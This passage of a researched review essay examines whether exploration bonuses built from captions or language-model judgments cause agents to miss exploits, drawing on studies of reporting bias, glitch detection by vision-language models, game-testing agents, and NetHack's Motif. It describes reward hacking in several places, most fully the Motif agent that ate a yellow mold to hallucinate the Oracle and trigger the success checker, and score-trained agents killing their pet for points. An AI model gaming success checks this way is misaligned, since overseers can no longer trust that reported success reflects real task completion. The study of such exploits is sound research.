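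*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces the bias to rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Cooperative speakers stay relevant, try to be clear, avoid claims they lack evidence for, and say as much as the listener needs and no more. So someone who posts a photograph of a crowd at a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many people are there.

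The same rules lead people to mention what is unusual. Kamath and colleagues repeat a well-known example from research on text, in which "people murder" is more likely to appear than "people breathe". In Misra and colleagues' examples, a caption calls a Vespa yellow but doesn't give the colour of a bunch of bananas. Omitting "yellow" there loses almost nothing, because readers assume bananas are yellow, and a writer would probably have mentioned the colour if they were blue.

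Reporting bias alone doesn't show that captions will miss exploits. A person who saw a character walk through a wall would probably mention it, because it is so striking. Reporting bias should mostly hide differences that are neither obvious enough to assume nor striking enough to mention.

### Four kinds of information that captions rarely contain

Kamath and colleagues used Grice's rules to predict four such omissions:

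- **Spatial relations.** People write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left is meant.
- **Counts.** Counting six cats takes effort, and readers rarely care whether there were six or seven.
- **Negation.** Nobody looks at a picture of a cat and a dog and writes that there are no parrots in it.
- **Time.** A caption for a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will later fall, which is either too obvious to mention or more than the writer can know.

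They then searched the training data of three families of vision-language models for telltale words, such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they read 100 matches for each kind of information in each collection and scaled the counts down accordingly. The table gives the estimated percentage of entries that contain each kind.

| Training data | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
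|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (image descriptions taken from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by crowd workers) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo (partly spoken descriptions) | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The true spatial rates are probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, because the search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". COCO's temporal rate is low because its instructions told people not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture.

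The LLaVA row matters for exploration because a language model wrote much of that data. Using a model as the captioner doesn't remove the bias and can add errors. Many of the matches that Kamath and colleagues rejected in the LLaVA data were false, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

Each omission can hide a difference that an agent needs to find. In these invented examples, both states in a row would plausibly get the same caption:

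| Omission | Shared caption | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | "a ramp beside a wall" | The ramp is on the players' side | The ramp has gone through to the far side |
| Counting | "a character holding some coins" | 10 coins | 20 coins, after a bug has duplicated them |
| Negation | "an alarm on a wall" | The alarm is switched on | The alarm is not switched on |
| Temporal | "two lit lamps" | The left lamp was lit first | The right lamp was lit first, which unlocks a door |

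As in the corridor, a count-based bonus would be no larger for the state the agent has never visited than for the familiar one. The lamps are the hardest case to fix because the two states can look identical on screen, so even a detailed caption would merge them if it were based on a single frame.

### Whether models inherit the omissions

A model might still learn about position or number from the few captions that mention them. Kamath and colleagues tested this with four sets of questions about images. In the spatial test, for example, the model chooses the right caption for a photograph of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. People got everything right, and the ten models trained on open data scored 54 percentage points lower on average.

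| Correct answers (%) | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14 version) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Six of the ten open models are versions of CLIP, and they pull the average down. The best Molmo model was about 27 points behind people, and o1, whose training data is secret, was only 13 points behind.

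Kamath and colleagues argue that scale won't close the gap, because people leave out the same things however many captions a company collects. They compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and amount of training data. More computing power didn't improve results on the spatial and temporal questions, and it helped very little with negation. It helped with counting, but matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, so the omissions aren't peculiar to English.

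This is good evidence about larger versions of CLIP trained on the same kind of data. It doesn't show that vision-language models in general can't improve, and o1's scores suggest that they can. The content of the training captions seems to matter more than their number. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to include all four kinds of information, the share of captions with temporal information rose from 2% to 44%, and the share with negation rose from 2% to 52%.

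Misra and colleagues had already shown that a model trained only on captions needn't copy every omission in them. They split each prediction into two parts, whether something is in the picture and whether a person would mention it, which made the model better at recognising what was there.

The scores don't directly measure what an exploring agent would miss, and they may overstate the problem for bonuses based on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP scores below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not", which is a fault in how it handles text. A bonus that compares only images, like the one Tam and colleagues tested, doesn't use the part of CLIP that processes text. Two photographs can have clearly different embeddings even if CLIP can't match either one to the phrase "left of".

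The scores may understate the problem for written captions. A model that can answer a question about position won't necessarily mention position when describing a scene, and the bonus depends on what it mentions.

### Whether a captioner notices a glitch

Video-game glitches are a closer test because many exploits look like glitches. In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders' trick depended on a ramp passing through a solid wall, which game testers call clipping.

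*GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests 11 models on 593 images of glitches from 205 games, including floating people, invisible cars and rain indoors. It uses three prompts: what is unusual about the image, what is wrong with it, and "Describe the image in detail", which is an ordinary captioning prompt. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, included the glitch in 64.9% of its detailed descriptions, but in only 57.2% of its answers about what was unusual and 29.5% of its answers about what was wrong. The best open model included it in 30.5% of its descriptions.

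The gap between GPT-4V's scores is encouraging for caption bonuses. The model often described the odd detail without recognising it as a mistake, and the description alone would be enough for a bonus, which only requires the caption to be different.

However, these figures are probably too high for exploits in general. Most of the images came from a Reddit forum where players share funny glitches, so somebody had already found each one worth posting. Taesiri and colleagues also removed glitches that a person couldn't recognise from one frame. The language model used for grading also accepted more answers than human graders did, 60% compared with 50% in a sample of 20 GPT-4V answers.

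Newer models do better when asked directly whether a glitch is present. In *VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered correctly for 82.8% of images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78.1% of videos. But captioning is closer to writing a report, and the best models could write a useful report for only about half of the glitches. All of them struggled with twisted bodies and subtle clipping.

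Two benchmarks from April 2026 examine what makes glitches hard to notice. *RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified shooting game to produce five kinds of glitch: missing objects, clipping, floating, corrupted textures and wrong lighting. It tests models on 500 frames with a glitch and 500 without, showing each frame first alone and then next to a normal frame of a similar scene from the same video. When shown a robot with a missing arm, GPT-5 answered that everything was present. It detected the missing arm once it had a picture of the intact robot for comparison.

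In July, Sony researchers Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues tested newer models in a set-up much like the corridor with a gap in its wall (*Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, 2026). An agent explored a game level while the researchers randomly switched off the code that makes some objects solid. They then asked models which frames contained a glitch. The normal frames included easy ones, with the character in an open space, and ambiguous ones, with the character close to a wall or partly hidden.

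The table combines the two studies. The rates for normal frames follow from the accuracy and detection rates that the researchers report.

| What the model saw | Model | Glitches flagged | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of glitch, one frame | GPT-5 | 34% | 4% |
| The same, with a normal frame to compare | GPT-5 | 64% | 10% |
| Five kinds of glitch, one frame | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 61% | 27% |
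| The same, with a normal frame to compare | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98% | 72% |
| Clipping, random normal frames | GPT-5.5 | 74% | 43% |
| Clipping, ambiguous normal frames | GPT-5.5 | 74% | 63% |
| Clipping, random normal frames | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82% | 39% |
| Clipping, ambiguous normal frames | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82% | 61% |

For exploration, false alarms matter as much as misses. If a captioner writes "the robot is passing through the wall" both when the robot is doing so and when it is only standing close, the agent uses up the bonus by standing near walls and gets nothing extra for finding one it can walk through. Celemin and colleagues conclude that models treat closeness as evidence of clipping because they can't judge depth well enough. They add that many of the frames would be hard for a human tester too.

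The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on GPT-5.5. When it had to describe the scene before deciding, it flagged 39% of the clipping frames instead of 74%. With extra information about the game and some examples, it flagged 26%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed between 82% and 94% with every prompt. So a designer can't assume that a more careful prompt makes a captioner more observant. These models are not the latest, and newer ones may do better.

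### Describing a glitch without a hint

In all of these tests except the detailed descriptions and the bug reports, a model is asked to look for a problem. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the other April benchmark, also requires the model to describe any glitches in a gameplay video in its own words and say when they occur. The benchmark has 5,238 videos from 120 games. Its main score for descriptions, F1, combines the share of real glitches that a model describes well with the share of its descriptions that are right.

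The best unassisted model scored 26%, and six open models averaged 14%. In a clip from *Human: Fall Flat*, a game whose characters are meant to be floppy, one model reported the bending limbs as a glitch and missed a crane that was coming apart. An agent whose exploration bonus depended on that model's captions would have received a bonus for ordinary movement but none for the broken crane.

Zheng and colleagues then built a system around the open models. It first summarises the whole video to give the model a baseline for what is normal in this game. At each suspicious moment it can zoom in, track an object or run a specific query. One copy of the model generates the case that the event is a glitch, another searches for a different explanation, and a third decides between them. The system raised the open models' average to 36%. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the improvement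 is more informative than the scores.

Real test footage is harder for vision-language models than a curated benchmark. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model on 19,738 frames from 41 hours of professional game-testing video. With a single prompt, only half of the frames the model flagged contained a bug.

### Changes that no single frame shows

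Captioners seem weakest at describing change over time. For *TempGlitch*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) built a set of videos in which the glitch is visible only by comparing frames. Twelve models did little better than guessing. Some missed most glitches, while others also flagged normal videos. Larger models and more frames per second didn't reliably help.

*What's the Catch?* (2026) tested models on image sequences in which either one image was replaced with random noise or two neighbouring images were swapped. The models consistently noticed the noise, but in the main test they were generally near chance at noticing the swap.

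o1's 97% on Kamath and colleagues' temporal questions need not conflict with these results. Those questions show one picture and ask whether it comes before or after some event, so a model never has to compare two moments and can often work out the answer from general knowledge.

A captioner would have to compare moments to report many exploits. In CoastRunners, every frame shows a boat hitting a target or heading for one, and only the repetition is odd, so a captioner that describes each frame separately can't report it. One that describes what has changed since the last frame, like the captioner in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, would at least report a stack of coins doubling, if it could detect the difference.

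Models also have trouble judging which visual differences matter. In one *VideoGameQA-Bench* task, a model must decide whether two screenshots differ in a way that matters, given a list of acceptable variations. A captioner makes much the same decision whenever it gives two states the same caption or different ones. The best model was right 45.2% of the time, which is still the best reported result according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a September 2026 survey.

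### Captioners that leave out less

A program that reads a simulator's internal records has none of these weaknesses. Celemin and colleagues needed correct labels for their clipping frames, so they had the game engine mark every visible boundary where two solid objects intersected. A captioning program could report these intersections at every step, along with exact positions, the number of coins, whether the alarm is on and which lamp came on first. That would remove all four omissions that Kamath and colleagues describe.

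But the program covers only what its author thought of. The Sony team could label clipping because they were studying it, and they still had to decide which intersections were too small to count. A designer who suspects that walls might not be solid can add a message for that case, but is also likely to fix the walls.

Asking for longer captions is an easier way to get more detail, but people write more of what they already tended to include. Kamath and colleagues asked people for captions of at least 50 words instead of 8. Out of 50 captions, 25 included a count and 10 a spatial relation, about double the earlier rates. None contained negation or temporal information.

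A normal frame for comparison helps more, because it shows the model what to expect, but choosing that frame automatically is hard. The best automatic method in *RefGlitch-Bench* used the latest frame that the model itself had judged normal. With this method, GPT-5 flagged 48% of the glitches, compared with 64% when people chose the frame. In footage from real games, a third of the frames the method chose contained a glitch themselves. An exploring agent would face the same difficulty if it had already spent some time inside an exploit.

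### How much of what is missing matters

Most omissions probably don't harm an exploring agent. If a caption mentions three objects out of eight, the other five are usually minor, and an agent that has to fetch a ball doesn't need to know about the vase in the background. Omitting typical properties is even safer, since a property that every banana shares can't distinguish one banana from another. These studies show that captioners merge states, but none measures how often an omitted difference changes what an agent should do.

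What people leave out also depends on what they think the reader wants to know. Kamath and colleagues point out that a writer who knows a photograph shows somebody's newly adopted cat will describe the cat and the dog differently. Similarly, a person or model that knows the agent's task would probably mention the position of the key or the number of coins if the task obviously depended on it. This should keep an agent from missing the ordinary steps of a task. It helps much less when the designer never connected the important difference with the task, as with an unintended exploit or a solution nobody had thought of.

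## What exploration shaped by human expectations fails to find

Designers often leave a difference out of the captions because nobody expected it to matter. Better captions would only partly solve this, because expectations also affect where an explorer looks first and when it stops looking. Both effects appear in experiments on people and in game testing, where the job is to find what the designers didn't expect.

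### How expectations help people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on expectations by taking them away. They designed a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made altered versions, most of which hid something players normally rely on by redrawing the game. The reward and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, knowing that they should finish quickly but not what finishing involved.

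| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the third row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
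| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these object cues are missing | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

Players took about eleven times as long without any of the visual cues. The true difference may be larger, since many people gave up on the last version and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing.

Recognising the objects helped players decide what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Wrong expectations slowed players more than having none. When the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like dangers, players needed 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes with plain blocks.

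But knowing which things were objects helped players even more. With plain blocks, they could at least go from one block to the next, but the decoys removed that option. Captions mostly list objects, so an agent rewarded for new captions acts on one of the most useful human expectations, that distinct objects are worth visiting.

The last column of the table shows how expectations save time. Players who have them visit far fewer states.

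Dubey and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game. Removing meanings, objects or cues about where one can walk did not significantly change the agent's performance, so the redrawn games probably weren't just harder to see. The agent needed about 4 million actions, whereas people needed about 3,000 with meaningful pictures and 6,500 without. People still needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent without meaningful pictures, so much of their advantage in that game came from something else.

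### Rewards in unmarked places

In the paper's discussion, Dubey and colleagues describe a much simpler game in which the same expectations hurt players. It shows a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The thirty people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random, run 30 times, collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

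This is a small demonstration, and Dubey and colleagues don't report how long anyone played or whether players saw a score. A player who thinks the task is to reach the princess has no reason to wander. Random movement also works only when the rewards are close by. In the smaller platform game, a standard algorithm without a curiosity bonus was still far from finishing after 10 million steps.

How much of this applies to an agent guided by captions depends on its design. An agent that counts captions would probably neglect the empty space, since "a robot standing on the floor" describes nearly all of it. But unlike the people, it doesn't believe the princess is the goal, and its bonus for reaching her fades. It also trains for thousands of episodes, and its random early moves would probably reach some of the unmarked rewards, after which it would learn from the task reward to go back. It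 might well do better than people did in a game this small, but in a larger one, where random moves don't reach the rewards, it could miss them for good.

An agent whose goals come from a language model, as in Du and colleagues' ELLM, resembles the human players more closely. If asked for a sensible goal in this game, the model will very likely suggest the princess and is unlikely to suggest a patch of empty floor.

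Searching the expected places first only slightly delays finding a prize elsewhere. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 places, five of which look promising, and a searcher checks each place at most once. In random order, finding the prize takes 50.5 checks on average. If the searcher starts with the promising places, finding a prize in one of them takes 3 checks on average, about a seventeenth as many, and finding one anywhere else takes 53, only 5% more. But a searcher who stops after the five promising places will never find a prize anywhere else.

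Dubey's players missed most of the reward because they stopped exploring and could not try again. An agent given only a caption bonus has a similar problem. Once it has used up the captions, nothing prompts it to search places that have no caption of their own.

### Language models that stop at a promising name

Austin, Suleman and Cheung found early stopping of this kind in language models (*Semantic Bandits*, 2026). A model repeatedly chose among three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, and only the labels varied. They scored the model by the reward it missed, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. Choosing at random would average 0.5.

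The figures below come from a version in which the model recommends clothes. The labels were either random strings of characters or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".

| Model | Random strings | Correct labels | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A standard algorithm that ignores labels scored 0.15. Correct labels let two of the models choose almost perfectly without exploring. When the labels were swapped, the same two models did much worse than chance, because they chose the option called "Highest", received 25 points and seldom or never tried the others. They explored much more when every reward was negative, even though the options differed by the same amounts. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale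 they expect, so a positive number looks good enough.

Gemini mostly ignored the labels, but its score rose to 0.56 when the labels were misleading and judging them required knowledge of clothes and customers. Each condition had only ten runs, so the figures are rough, though the largest differences are hard to attribute to chance. Those differences appeared in a task where trying each option once reveals everything.

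Tests that use misleading names are contrived, and names usually help. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language-model method for inferring an environment's rules did worse when less informative labels replaced meaningful names.

In an older experiment, *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the rules of Crafter to defy common sense, so that, for example, mining stone might yield diamonds and cows might attack. When they changed every kind of rule, the average reward of a simple GPT-4 agent fell from 7.7 to 0.7, and that of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent, fell from 11.5 to 5.1. The comparison favours DreamerV3, which trained for a million steps in each world, while the GPT-4 agent had to learn the new rules as it played.

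A second test separates discovering the rules from using them. In a world with two kinds of change, the GPT-4 agent earned 1.5, compared with 7.7 in the normal game. When Tang and colleagues told it the rules, it earned 4.9. Failing to discover the rules therefore explains much of the loss, but not all of it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may explore such worlds better.

### Testers that don't know how the game should go

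Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) at the games company Electronic Arts argue in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement learning agent can be useful for finding exploits because it has no information about how people are supposed to play a game.

Bergdahl and colleagues built a small game level in which one wall wasn't solid. A scripted tester never tried the wall, because it followed the walkable routes stored in the level's navigation map, and none of them went through it. The learning agent soon walked through, but it was rewarded for every step towards a goal, and the wall blocked a shorter route there. The experiment shows that an agent will take a shortcut that no script includes, but it doesn't compare the agent with a person or with an agent guided by language. The researchers even credit human testers with covering games well,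 because they play in different styles.

A second study from the same group removed the goals. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave 320 agents a reward for novelty alone, which they measured by position on the map:

bonus = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

Here N is the number of visits to the nearest recorded point, and the agents recorded a new point whenever they were more than 5 metres from every existing one. In about 24 hours they covered 90% of a map 500 metres square, full of climbs and sequences of jumps. An agent that moved at random couldn't get through the hard sections, even though it restarted from the same kinds of places. So a lack of expectations wasn't enough, and the agents also needed a reward for exploring.

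The agents got out through a gap that the researchers left in a wall on purpose. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. In one place, an agent could get stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky. In another, the slope of a corner let agents climb a wall that they were only supposed to get up by elevator.

An agent that gets through a wall that should be solid earns close to 0.5 for each point it reaches, because every point there is new, whether or not anyone would think to describe it. But Gordillo and colleagues counted only position. Their agents would have earned nothing for finding that dropping a coin duplicates it, because the player doesn't move. A measure that doesn't use language also misses some states, because a designer still has to decide what to measure.

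### Six exploits from one experiment

An agent without human expectations can also stop exploring too early. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacking player from scratch 20 times, with a reward for scoring. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. Both shots worked well, so the reward gave the agent no incentive to find others.

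Their method, RAID, removes the reward for solutions that earlier agents have found:

1. Train an agent to score.
2. Record its usual type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals.
3. Train a new agent, which earns nothing for a goal with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position.
4. Repeat, adding each successful strategy to the list.

The longer of two runs took 48 hours and trained 30 agents, of which 19 found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The flaws remained because the experiment used an old version of the game.

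Skilled people had already found all six, so this is good evidence that an agent can rediscover what they find, but not that people miss things. Someone also had to review the strategies, because RAID can't separate exploits from legitimate ways to score.

The study is relevant to captions because its measure of novelty combined a named shot type with position coordinates. One run found three backhand strategies from different parts of the ice. If novelty had been measured by a caption such as "scores with a backhand", the reward for backhands would have disappeared after the first. Measuring position alone would also have missed strategies, since some agents scored from nearly the same spot with different shots.

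Fuchs and colleagues remark that exploits are "hard to define before first seeing them", and they ran into this difficulty themselves. Although they were looking for exploits, they at first recorded a strategy only if the player took a shot, and some agents learned to score without shooting. These goals went unrecorded, so the reward for them was never removed. The omission didn't prevent the discovery, because the agents were rewarded for scoring and not for the description. If the reward had been a bonus for new descriptions, the same omission would have removed the incentive to look for such goals.

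### A gait that nobody thought possible

The robot that learned to move on its hips came from a search by Batra and colleagues in which the measure was entirely numerical. Their method, which *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out, describes each gait by one number per foot:

m = steps in which the foot touches the ground / all steps in the episode

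Each foot scores 1 if it never leaves the ground and 0 if it never touches it. The search tries to find gaits across the whole range of values for both feet. Batra and colleagues had thought 0 was unreachable, they told Dharna and colleagues, because the robot would have to walk without ever putting a foot down. Without the rule that ended a trial after a fall, the robot reached values near 0 for both feet, gliding with its torso and hands in the air.

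The number mattered for two reasons. First, its range included a result the researchers believed impossible. A list of gaits to look for, such as walking, running, hopping and shuffling, would have contained only gaits they could imagine. The numerical scale had a place for the supposedly impossible gait from the start, and the search kept looking for a gait to fill it.

Second, numbers have an order. A gait with 20% foot contact is closer to zero than one with 40%, and the method estimates which small changes to the robot's behaviour reduce contact, so it can approach a strange gait gradually. A captioner would surely report that the robot had fallen over, and a caption bonus would reward the first few falls. But "the robot is on the ground" describes both useless thrashing and the start of a glide, so the bonus wouldn't help the robot get from thrashing to gliding, though a reward for moving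 forward might.

The number also fails to distinguish some gaits. Sliding on the hips and sliding on the back both score zero, so the search would treat them as the same gait. The search could not have found the glide with any measure while the rule about falling was in force, because it would have ended each attempt at once. The researchers had to give up the expectation that a fallen robot has failed before they could use the measure to show that another expectation was wrong.

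### Can an explorer have both?

Human expectations might therefore seem a poor guide for finding the unexpected. The main evidence against this view comes from Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*. Their system, TITAN, uses the language model GPT-4o to test large online role-playing games. They compared it with professional testers, with GPT-4o in a simpler set-up, and with Wuji, a reinforcement learning tester that earns rewards for both progress and novelty. These are the results for ten tasks in the first of two commercial games:

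| Tester | Tasks completed | States covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 27% | 2 |
| Wuji | 74% | 63% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, simpler set-up | 84% | 50% | 5 |
| TITAN | 96% | 72% | 9 |

The people behaved much like Dubey's players. They knew how such games work and finished every task, but they saw the least of the game and found the fewest bugs. But TITAN, the best explorer, also relied on human knowledge, from a language model and expert testers' rules. One bug it found let a character pass through walls and floors into an empty void. Another sometimes ended a task after five kills instead of six, which TITAN exposed by leaving a fight to do something else.

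Knowing how games work probably helped TITAN get past places where an uninformed agent gets stuck. Wuji never completed the longest task in this game, although it had only an hour per task to train and explore. But TITAN's language model found no more bugs than Wuji when used in the simpler set-up. TITAN also records the states it has visited, prefers actions it hasn't tried, and reconsiders its plan when it stops making progress. When Wang and colleagues removed the part that does this, coverage fell from 72% to 55% and the number of bugs found fell from nine to seven. TITAN also found the most bugs in the second game, with six, although the paper's two tables disagree about how many the others found.

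These results fit the search through 100 places, where relying on expectations does little harm as long as something keeps the explorer looking afterwards. In TITAN, a record of visited states does this, but human expectations shape the record too. Experts decided which features of the game it includes and how finely to divide them. Health, for instance, is recorded as high, medium or low, and anything under 20% is low. If a bug appears only when a character has exactly one point of health left, the record doesn't prompt TITAN to seek out that state.

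## Whether language-guided agents find fewer exploits: the evidence

An explorer that follows human expectations will miss some exploits, but hardly anyone has tested directly whether it finds fewer overall. The best-documented case is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which built a bonus for NetHack from a language model's preferences. Its agent learned an exploit that agents without the language model had not found.

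### How Motif turns messages into a bonus

NetHack prints a message on only about 10–20% of its screens, for example when a door opens, a monster dies or the player walks into a wall. Motif uses these messages as captions:

1. Train an ordinary agent on the game's score and save screens as it improves. Klissarov and colleagues saved about 10 million and drew 500,000 pairs from them.
2. Show the two messages in each pair to the language model Llama 2 and ask which is the better sign of progress. The prompt mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as good signs. The model may also answer that neither message is better.
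3. Train a small network, the reward model, to give each message m a rating r(m) that reproduces these choices.
4. Train a new agent with a bonus based on the ratings.

In the third step, the reward model assumes that Llama 2 prefers message a to message b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

so a message rated one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The bonus in the last step is

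b(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least the median rating, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The cut-off at the median removes ratings that are mostly noise. Dividing by N³ means that a message earns an eighth of its rating the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. Even if it came up forever, it would earn only about 1.2 times its rating in total. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, pursuing armour and weapons that the language model approved of but that they had no actions for using.

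Motif therefore combines a model of interestingness with an episodic count of captions. Screens without a message all share the same empty caption, so an agent earns almost nothing for anything that happens on them. If leaving states unnamed protects agents from exploits, Motif's agents should have been well protected.

### Higher scores and fewer dead pets

An agent trained only on Motif's bonus reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score, and an agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to how the agents played. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, before it was strong enough to fight them. The bonus-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both fought well and then descended.

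The language model's ratings were imperfect. The highest-rated messages included "The door opens." and "You find a hidden passage.", but also "It's a wall." The model also tended to rate longer messages higher.

One result supports the view that language guidance prevents bad behaviour. Players start NetHack with a pet that helps them fight. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the player more points. The agent trained on the game's score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on Motif's bonus did so in 33.4%, although that figure varied a lot between runs. The reward model also gave one of its lowest ratings to a message about kicking the kitten.

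However, the second agent wasn't rewarded for points, so it had less reason to kill the pet. A fairer test would use an agent that receives both rewards. The restraint also comes from the language model rating a captioned act poorly, so it isn't evidence that missing captions prevent exploits. The restraint depends on the prompt too. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted the language model to prefer agents that fight, a message about attacking the player's dog was among those that rose most in the ranking.

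### How the agent hallucinated the Oracle

In NetHack's Oracle task, an agent earns 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent trained on task reward alone never got there. With Motif's bonus added, the success rate rose to about 30%, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues, retelling the case in 2026, give 40% and don't explain the difference.)

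When Klissarov and colleagues looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it almost never left the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. It stayed alive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it came across a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes the player's character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees each monster as some other, randomly chosen one, and the appearance keeps changing.
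3. It found another monster and stayed near it without fighting, even if the monster attacked.
4. Sooner or later the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checks for success went by appearances, so it ended the task and paid the reward.

The odds explain the strange-looking third step, in which an agent that normally attacks monsters has to learn to hold back. Suppose there are 400 possible appearances, all equally likely, and the monster takes a new one every turn. If the agent kills the monster after 5 turns, the chance that it has seen the Oracle is about 1%. If it waits 100 turns, the chance is 22%, and after 300 turns it is 53%.

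The bonus for going down stairs was far too small to draw the agent away from this exploit. The agent maximised a weighted sum in which the 50 points for a success had a weight of 10 and the bonus had a weight of 0.1. A success was therefore worth 500 before discounting, as much as 5,000 new messages with a rating of 1, which is more than the agent could realistically find.

Klissarov and colleagues then closed the loophole by counting a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif still solved the task, though less often. So the agent could have learned to solve the task without the exploit, but the exploit was easier. The success rate alone didn't show which solution the agent had learned.

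### Did the exploit have captions?

Klissarov and colleagues list some of the highest- and lowest-rated messages, and most steps of the exploit have a close counterpart among them. Nobody has published all the messages that the agent saw while it learned the exploit.

| Step | Closest messages in the lists | Likely effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a yellow mold | None | None |
| Kill it | "You kill the newt!", "You kill the grid bug!" (high) | Encourages the step |
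| Eat the corpse | "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" (high) | Encourages the step |
| Hallucinate | "Everything looks SO boring now." (low) | Unclear |
| Stay near a monster without attacking | None | None, or against it, since fighting earns a bonus |

The message in the fourth row appears when a hallucination wears off, so the saved screens probably included some hallucinations. The lists don't show how the reward model rated the start of a hallucination.

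The agent probably built the exploit largely from steps that have names, though this is an inference. Killing monsters and walking over their corpses are ordinary events in NetHack, and Motif rewarded both, but nobody expected the combination. The caption of each step leaves out what matters about it, because "eat it?" reads the same whether the corpse is harmless food or a way to fool the success checker. Only the last part of the exploit appears to be unnamed, and there the task reward could guide learning instead, since a single lucky hallucination earns the full 50 points.

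Having captions for the parts of the exploit wasn't enough for an agent to find it. In one control, Klissarov and colleagues dropped the language model and gave every message the same value of 1, which makes the bonus close to plain caption novelty. That agent made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, by either route. Neither did agents with three novelty bonuses that don't use the meaning of messages (random network distillation, NovelD and E3B). The exploit requires an agent to survive for thousands of turns and win fights, and Motif's ratings helped its agent learn to do both.

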